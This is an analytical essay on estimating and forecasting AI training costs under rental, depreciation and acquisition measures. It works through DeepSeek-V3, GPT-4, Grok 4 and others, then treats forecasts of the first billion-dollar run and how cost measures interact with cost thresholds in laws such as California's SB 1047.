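OPT-175B, a model that Meta trained to match GPT-3, is a better test because its developers kept a log. The run took 793.5 hours on a cluster that cost $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total. The cloud method gives $1.5 million, 25% too low, and the amortised method gives $0.7 million, 65% too low. Adding a 10% return raises the amortised estimate only to about $0.9 million. Cottier and colleagues suggest that the cluster cost more per hour than its number of GPUs implies, or that the $2,500 in the log was approximate.

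Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised method for leading models wherever it is feasible, because large developers pay less than cloud prices suggest. The two checks don't support that preference, since the amortised estimate was too low both times. For OPT-175B even the cloud estimate was too low, although it should be too high for a company that owns its chips. Two small runs can't show that the method is wrong for GPT-4, because a company that buys tens of thousands of chips gets better prices. But the amortised method leaves out the return on capital, which lowers every estimate, so it is safer to treat the $40 million for GPT-4 as a low estimate than as a central one.

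### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.788 million chip-hours of training on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

| Stage | H800-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
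| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Further training to follow instructions | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The total is a rental-rate estimate rather than the amount DeepSeek paid, since the company used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s. The $2 hourly rate was fair at the time. One-year H100 contracts cost $1.90 to $2.10 an hour in late 2024, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that another Chinese developer, MiniMax, valued 258,048 H800-hours at $0.53 million, or about $2.05 each. At the on-demand H100 rate of about $3, the total would have been $8.4 million. Signing a one-year contract for 2,048 chips to get the $2 rate would have cost $36 million and left ten months of computing after the run.

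The owner's cost is similar. At $30,000 a chip, with Cottier and colleagues' allowances for servers and networking, the cluster would have cost about $124 million. If the chips were two years old when training began, their value under the formula was $65 million. The run cost $3.3 million in depreciation, $0.3 million in electricity and $1.0 million for a 10% return on capital, or $4.5 million in total. Valuing each chip instead at $26,000, which a new H100 still cost in late 2025, gives $7.3 million. The reported $5.6 million lies between these two estimates.

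Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had under-reported its computing. Epoch AI estimated from the size of the model and its training data that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in the reported hours, the cluster would have had to run at about 23% of its top speed, which is unremarkable and suggests that the reported hours are, if anything, high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict a similar 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its dollar estimate was only $2.9 million because it priced an hour at about $1.16. DeepSeek's figures were 12% higher for GPU-hours and more than 70% higher for the price of an hour.

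The larger dispute was over the costs excluded from DeepSeek's figure of roughly $6 million for V3. DeepSeek had explained in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% as readers compared the figure with the billions that American companies were spending.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, called the comparison wrong. They estimate that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. They also object that the $6 million excludes research and the total cost of owning the hardware. They are right about research, but the objection about ownership is mistaken if $2 was a fair rent, because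 a market rent covers the owner's costs.

The $1.6 billion is the acquisition cost of a whole fleet, which two companies used for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. It is not the cost of V3, just as the $800 million of hardware is not the cost of GPT-4. At rental prices, V3's final run cost $5.6 million and GPT-4's cost $78 million, about 14 times as much. Comparing V3's rental cost with the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware makes the gap look ten times as large.

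In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the $6 million as the cost of one run but objected to comparing it with billions for American models. He wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that DeepSeek's chips were worth around $1 billion, so its total spending was not vastly different from that of American developers. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls on chips, but his distinction between the cost of a run and a company's total spending is sound.

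Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that experiments for V3's main training used two to four times the computing DeepSeek reported, or $11 million to $22 million at the same $2 an hour. It puts DeepSeek's yearly costs, including staff and other work, nearer $500 million.

Epoch AI estimated that the extra training for R1 cost about $1 million, and thought the true figure was equally likely to be higher or lower. DeepSeek later disclosed a cost of $294,000 for training on 512 H800s, according to CTV News. The estimate was about 3.4 times the disclosed figure, slightly outside the factor of three that Cottier and colleagues allow for chip-hours. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, which many headlines left out.

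### Newer models

Few developers of the largest models publish enough data to repeat these calculations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training data size or training time for several of their most demanding models. Three newer models have usable figures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Reflection's account of training Beam implies about 3.0 million GB300-hours, excluding the days when the company used the cluster for other work. Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours for xAI's Grok 4.

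The next table shows the cost of each training run under Cottier and colleagues' formula, assuming that the chips for gpt-oss-120b and Grok 4 had been on the market for two and a half years, and that Beam's chips were new and cost about $51,000 each, including networking.

| Model | Chip-hours | Loss of value plus electricity | With a 10% return | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 million | $3.5 million | $4.5 million | $5.6 million at $2.00 |
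| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 2.1 million | $2.3 million | $2.9 million | $4.1 million at $1.95 |
| Beam (2026) | 3.0 million | $6.1 million | $7.9 million | $11 million to $20 million at $3.60 to $6.75 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 246 million | $280 million | $360 million | $490 million at about $2.00 |

Beam's rental range runs from the estimated contract price in October 2025 to the hourly rent for a similar chip in September 2026, after rents had risen steeply.

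Epoch AI estimates the owner's cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, the same as its rental estimate. It spreads the chips' purchase price over the period in which better hardware should make them obsolete, and assigns the run its share. The formula in the table instead starts from what 30-month-old H100s should be worth, which is less than half their launch price. The purchase price is probably a better starting point here, because xAI built its cluster in 2024, when H100s were still expensive. But Epoch AI's figure omits the required return, which could add $100 million or more and make owning the chips more expensive than renting them. That is plausible because rents on H100s had been falling for two years by the time of the run.

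Grok 4's chip-hours are uncertain too, since Epoch AI inferred them from xAI's vague statements about how much it had scaled up from the previous model. Estimates of the run's carbon emissions differ by a factor of two, from 72,816 tonnes in the AI Index to about 150,000 from Epoch AI.

The acquisition cost of Grok 4's hardware depends on how many chips the training run used. The run would have taken about 100 days on 100,000 H100s, which is roughly $6 billion of hardware, or half as long on 200,000, which is roughly $12 billion. The chip-hours, rent and loss of value are the same in both cases.

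### The final run and all the work before it

The figures in these tables leave out experiments and failed attempts. For whole projects, Cottier and colleagues use a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a middle value of 2.2, based on a few cases. OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 used 14% as much computing as the main one, which sets a minimum. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at about twice that of the largest run. BLOOM's final run used 37% of the project's energy, which implies a total 2.7 times as large as that run.

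Staff costs add to the $90 million that this method gives for GPT-4's hardware. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined this closely, pay for researchers and engineers, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost, and hardware made up 47% to 64%. The staff figures are rough, because they come from lists of contributors and a guess at how much time each person gave. If hardware was 47% to 64% of GPT-4's total, developing the model cost $140 million to $190 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put the cost at more than $100 million. That fits the whole project better than a $40 million final run, though he didn't explain what he was counting.

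By 2024, final runs were a much smaller part of OpenAI's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and training, and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. The largest model OpenAI released in the following months was GPT-4.5, whose final run cost $400 million to $500 million, based on the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. Even the highest estimates for the final runs of GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, at $2 to $3 per chip-hour, total about $1.4 billion, less than a third of the $5 billion.

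OpenAI's total also includes spending on research for later models and on runs that it never released, so it doesn't show that Cottier and colleagues' factor is too low for a single model. The total is also uncertain, because it comes from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which relied on projections for the rest of the year, and because Epoch AI had to assume that the company was spreading its research spending over two years. OpenAI owned very little hardware at the time, so the $5 billion is mostly rent.

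## How does the choice of measure change forecasts of training cost?

Most forecasts of training cost extend a trend from past models. A measure that gives higher costs shifts the whole trend upwards, so the forecast reaches any given cost sooner. The growth rate changes only if the prices used in that measure rise or fall at a different pace from those used in other measures.

### Growth up to 2023

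Cottier and colleagues estimated growth rates from models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, including only those that were, at release, among the ten largest by compute used.

| Measure | Yearly growth | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of value plus electricity | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 | 41 |
| Cloud rental prices | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 | 36 |
| Acquisition cost | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 | 40 |
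| Loss of value plus electricity, without TPU models | about 3 times | 2.4 to 3.7 | 22 |

The first three rates are almost the same, so hardware prices and cloud prices must have fallen at similar rates over those years. Leaving out the models that Google trained on its own chips, whose prices are guesses, changes the growth rate more than switching measures does. The other depreciation rates that Cottier and colleagues tried had no significant effect on the trend.

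If one measure is always a fixed multiple of another, the two reach any given sum at different dates, and the gap between the dates is

years between the dates = ln(ratio of the measures) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If training costs grow 2.4-fold a year, two measures that differ by a factor of two will reach any given cost about nine and a half months apart. For a twentyfold gap, like the one between the cost of acquiring GPT-4's training hardware and the value that hardware lost during training, the difference is 3.4 years. Slower growth makes these periods longer, so at twofold growth a year the twentyfold gap corresponds to 4.3 years.

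Acquisition cost may not stay twenty times as large as loss of value. Longer training runs increase the loss of value but not the acquisition cost, and Cottier and colleagues cite an estimate that runs were getting 1.2 times longer each year. If so, acquisition cost should have grown by a factor of only 2.0 a year, and a twentyfold gap would shrink to eightfold in five years. They instead found that it grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and attributed the difference to the different models in each sample.

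### The billion-dollar training run

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and multiplied it by 2.4 for each year. The next table applies the same growth rate to GPT-4's cost under each measure.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Date of the first $1 billion run |
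|---|---|---|
| Loss of value plus electricity | $40 million | November 2026 |
| The same with a 10% return | $52 million | July 2026 |
| Cloud price, three-year commitment | $78 million | February 2026 |
| Acquisition cost | $800 million | June 2023 |

Uncertainty about the growth rate matters about as much as the choice between owning and renting. Using either end of the 90% interval for growth in the first measure moves the forecast date to March 2026 or November 2027. The cost estimate for GPT-4 could also be too high by a factor of three or too low by a factor of four, which would move the date by about a year and a half either way.

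Public estimates have fallen behind the forecast. If the trend had held, the record training cost would have reached about $750 million in July 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, which gives about $400 million, or growth of 2.0 times a year. Both figures are in 2023 dollars. At 3% inflation, the first $1 billion run would arrive about six weeks earlier if the threshold were in 2026 dollars.

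The shortfall may be due more to limited disclosure than to lower spending. Poleg charts the highest estimate so far, so the line stays flat until somebody can estimate a more expensive run. The current record is probably Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 at a training cost Epoch AI estimated at $490 million. Until then the record had grown nearly threefold a year, faster than the trend. It then seems to have stayed flat for a year, while the leading developers published too little for outsiders to estimate the cost of their newest models.

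A training cost of $400 million in July 2026 that grows by a factor of 2.4 a year would reach $1 billion in about August 2027. Cloud prices are about twice as high on average, so a cost measured with them would reach $1 billion in October 2026. The cost of buying the hardware for a single run passed $1 billion long ago, since the hardware for Grok 4 cost at least $6 billion.

The same ambiguity affects statements by developers. In April 2024 Dario Amodei said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues take this to mean the cost of using the hardware, which would put the figure well above their trend. If Amodei meant the price of the machines, the figure would be slightly below the trend.

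Power use gives a rough check on the acquisition trend. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the power capacity behind the largest runs grew by 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the largest run would grow from Gemini Ultra's 35 megawatts to one gigawatt in 2028. Gemini Ultra's hardware cost roughly $600 million, and growth of 2.5 times a year would raise that to about $29 billion by then. Epoch AI's data-centre figures imply about $19 billion for the servers and networking in a one-gigawatt site. The two figures are fairly close, given that the $29 billion estimate began with a guess at the price of a TPU.

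### When the measures grow at different rates

Two things determine how fast spending grows:

growth in spending = growth in computing × change in price per unit of computing

If a developer uses four times as much computing each year and the price per unit falls by 29%, its spending rises to 2.8 times the previous year's level, compared with four times if the price stays the same.

A forecast that multiplies growth in compute by the change in its price has to measure both in the same unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity counted in 8-bit calculations grew 2.6-fold. For the same hardware spending, the price of agent work therefore fell 43% relative to the price of arithmetic. A forecaster who multiplied growth in agent capacity by the falling price of arithmetic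 would predict far too much spending.

Twelve-month contract rents for Nvidia's B200 rose 22% between May and November 2026, while the price of computing speed in new hardware, falling at 29% a year, would have dropped about 16%. For a developer that doubled its computing over those six months, the cost of a run would have risen by a factor of 2.4 at contract rents and 1.7 under Cottier and colleagues' formula. The ratio between the two measures would have widened by 45%.

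### Five years with falling rents, and with flat rents

Suppose a training run at the end of 2026 uses $4.5 billion of new hardware full-time for 100 days, and renting the same chip-hours would cost $1 billion. With a 10% return and a 30% loss of value a year, the run's user cost is about $490 million before running costs.

This forecast has two scenarios. In both, the largest training run uses 2.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, new hardware gets 29% cheaper per unit of computing each year, and runs stay 100 days long. The 2.5 figure is the yearly growth since 2024 in the computing power of newly sold AI chips, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Rents per unit of computing fall as fast as hardware prices in one scenario and stay flat in the other.

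| Years from now | Acquisition cost | User cost | Rent, if rents fall 29% a year | Rent, if rents stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 1 | $8.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2 | $14 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 3 | $25 billion | $2.7 billion | $5.6 billion | $16 billion |
| 4 | $45 billion | $4.9 billion | $9.9 billion | $39 billion |
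| 5 | $79 billion | $8.6 billion | $18 billion | $98 billion |

With falling rents, all the measures grow about 1.8-fold a year, so a forecaster can convert one into another at any date. With flat rents, the rental bill grows 2.5-fold a year and is more than ten times the user cost by year five. The first $10 billion training run arrives after two and a half years at flat rents, four years at falling rents and a little over five years at user cost.

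The last row also shows why rents can't stay flat for five years while hardware keeps getting cheaper. Nobody would pay $98 billion to rent machines for 100 days if they could buy them for $79 billion. An owner needs 450 days of rent to recover the price of the hardware at the start, but only 226 by year two. Returns like that would attract new owners as soon as they could get chips and power. Flat rents are a reasonable guess for a year or two of shortage, but over five years they make sense only if hardware prices stop falling too. In that case, every measure grows 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware for the last run costs about $440 billion.

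Some forecasters instead start from budgets and estimate how much computing developers can get for the money. If budgets grow by 2.4 times a year, computing grows by 3.4 times a year when prices fall and by 2.4 times when they stay flat. After five years, a developer facing falling prices has 5.6 times as much computing as one that spent the same amount at flat prices. Forecasts of AI capabilities based on company spending therefore depend on an assumption about rents, even if the forecaster doesn't state it.

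### Depreciation in models of the whole economy

Economic models of AI also need a depreciation rate. Epoch AI's *GATE* tracks the world's stock of AI computing with a simple rule:

yearly change in the stock = new computing added − 0.30 × existing stock

The failure records behind the 0.30 rate support a rate nearer 0.04, as an earlier section explained. How much this matters depends on how fast purchases are growing. The next table gives the stock of computing as a number of years of purchases at the current pace.

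| Growth in computing purchased | Depreciation 0.04 | Depreciation 0.30 | Depreciation 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 times a year | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| None | 25 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

During a boom, most chips are new, so cutting the rate from 0.30 to 0.04 raises the stock by only 27%. If purchases stopped growing, the stock would eventually be more than seven times as large at the lower rate. That overstates the difference, because owners would retire most chips after seven to nine years. Even so, the stock would be at least twice as large as the model predicts. The assumption matters most when investment stalls.

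The depreciation rate also affects the cost of computing in the model. *GATE* justifies its 30% rate partly by obsolescence, but the model already includes the yearly hardware improvements that make old hardware obsolete, so it counts obsolescence twice, as in the single-chip case described earlier. If hardware improved by 41% a year and investors required a 10% return, the yearly cost of a dollar's worth of computing would be about 74 cents with the 30% rate and 48 cents with a 4% rate. The higher rate makes computing look about 50% more expensive, so the model would tend to predict too little investment in it and too slow a spread of automation.

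The criticism is weaker for two reasons. Owners who are short of power do scrap working chips to make room for better ones, which removes those chips from the stock. *GATE* also assumes that the cost of expansion rises more than quadratically with its speed, and in a boom this probably limits investment more than depreciation does.

### What developers spend in total

Forecasters can check estimates built up from single training runs against company accounts, such as those Anthropic published in 2026 when it filed to go public. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone,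 or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter.

In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You compares spending in that quarter, close to $40 billion at an annual rate, with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year from a higher base. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

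These totals are growing faster than the estimated cost of the largest training run, but they include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI splits Anthropic's 2025 bill into $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for running its models, using figures reported before the year ended.

Anthropic rents much of its computing, so its bill is closest to the rental measure. Poleg's record of about $400 million would be around $800 million at rental prices, or roughly a week of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter. The record is probably so small next to that spending partly because the final run has become a very small part of what developers do with their chips, and partly because developers have made much more expensive runs that outsiders can't price. We can't tell from the totals how much each explanation contributes, but they do show that the leading companies could easily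 afford a $1 billion run by 2026.

Part of the third-quarter jump in spending came from higher prices. The $9.9 billion includes $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost much more than the same computing under multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links this spending to the company's move from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third. These reports don't give the price gap from the filing, but if short-term computing cost 50% more, the same chip-hours would have cost $3.3 billion on long contracts, and about a sixth of the $9.9 billion would have been a premium for getting them quickly. Spending would then have grown faster than the amount of computing.

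The net loss in the same filing, $23.3 billion for the quarter, is less useful for estimating computing costs. Most of it must have come from items outside the company's operations, because the operating loss, which already includes computing, was only $567 million. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) is therefore wrong to attribute the net loss largely to computing.

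Rubio-Licht also reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. That period is more than four years long, so if payments grew smoothly from the third quarter's level, they would need to grow by only about 50% a year to total $448 billion. The commitments are a minimum, since the company can sign more contracts, but they are far below what growth of four times a year would require.

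### Dollar thresholds in law

The choice of measure can also decide which companies a law covers. California's SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The developer would have had to reasonably calculate that cost "using the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

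An earlier draft of SB 1047 had no dollar test and covered any model trained with 10²⁶ operations, or expected to be as capable as one trained with that many in 2024, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Mowshowitz considered the dollar test a large concession that limited the bill to a handful of big companies, and noted that developers would now need to know the market price of computing to know where the threshold was.

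A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 84 million chip-hours on H100s running at a third of their top speed. The table shows what that run would cost at several rates from earlier sections.

| Price per H100-hour | Cost of the run | Over $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $0.95, cheap marketplace offer | $80 million | no |
| $1.14, loss of value plus electricity, as for Grok 4 | $96 million | no |
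| $1.46, the same with a 10% return | $123 million | yes |
| $2.35, one-year contract in March 2026 | $198 million | yes |
| $7.40, hyperscaler list price | $623 million | yes |

At most cloud prices, any training run above the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also have exceeded its $100 million cost threshold. If the bill had measured cost by the hardware's loss of value to its owner, a company with old H100s could have trained a model of that size for just under $100 million. Using cloud prices treats owners and renters alike. The choice of measure matters most for Google, because Gemini Ultra cost about $30 million by loss of value and $191 million at cloud prices. GPT-4 would have been under $100 million on both measures. Neither model reached 10²⁶ operations.

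The bill did not define an "average" cloud price, and published prices for the same chip differ nearly eightfold. It also counted only the cost of the computing that trained the model. Including experiments, using Cottier and colleagues' middle factor of 2.2, would raise GPT-4's cost from $78 million to about $170 million. Crashes and slow running also raise a developer's measured cost, because they add chip-hours.

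The size of training run that a dollar limit covers changes with the price of computing. If that price fell by 29% a year from the March 2026 contract rate, and the limit rose with 3% inflation, then within two years a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost less than the limit. After five years, only runs above about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations would be covered. If rents stayed flat, the 10²⁶ run would still be covered after five years. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amount, which was tied to inflation, according to Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024).

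Early versions of New York's RAISE Act also relied on a $100 million test of computing cost. Lawmakers have since moved towards tests of company revenue. In California, an amendment to the bill that followed SB 1047 added a test of $100 million in annual revenue to the computing threshold, to spare small start-ups, according to a State Assembly analysis. Revenue is easier to check than the cost of a training run and doesn't depend on the price of a chip-hour, but a revenue test would miss a new company that spent billions on training before it had anything to sell.
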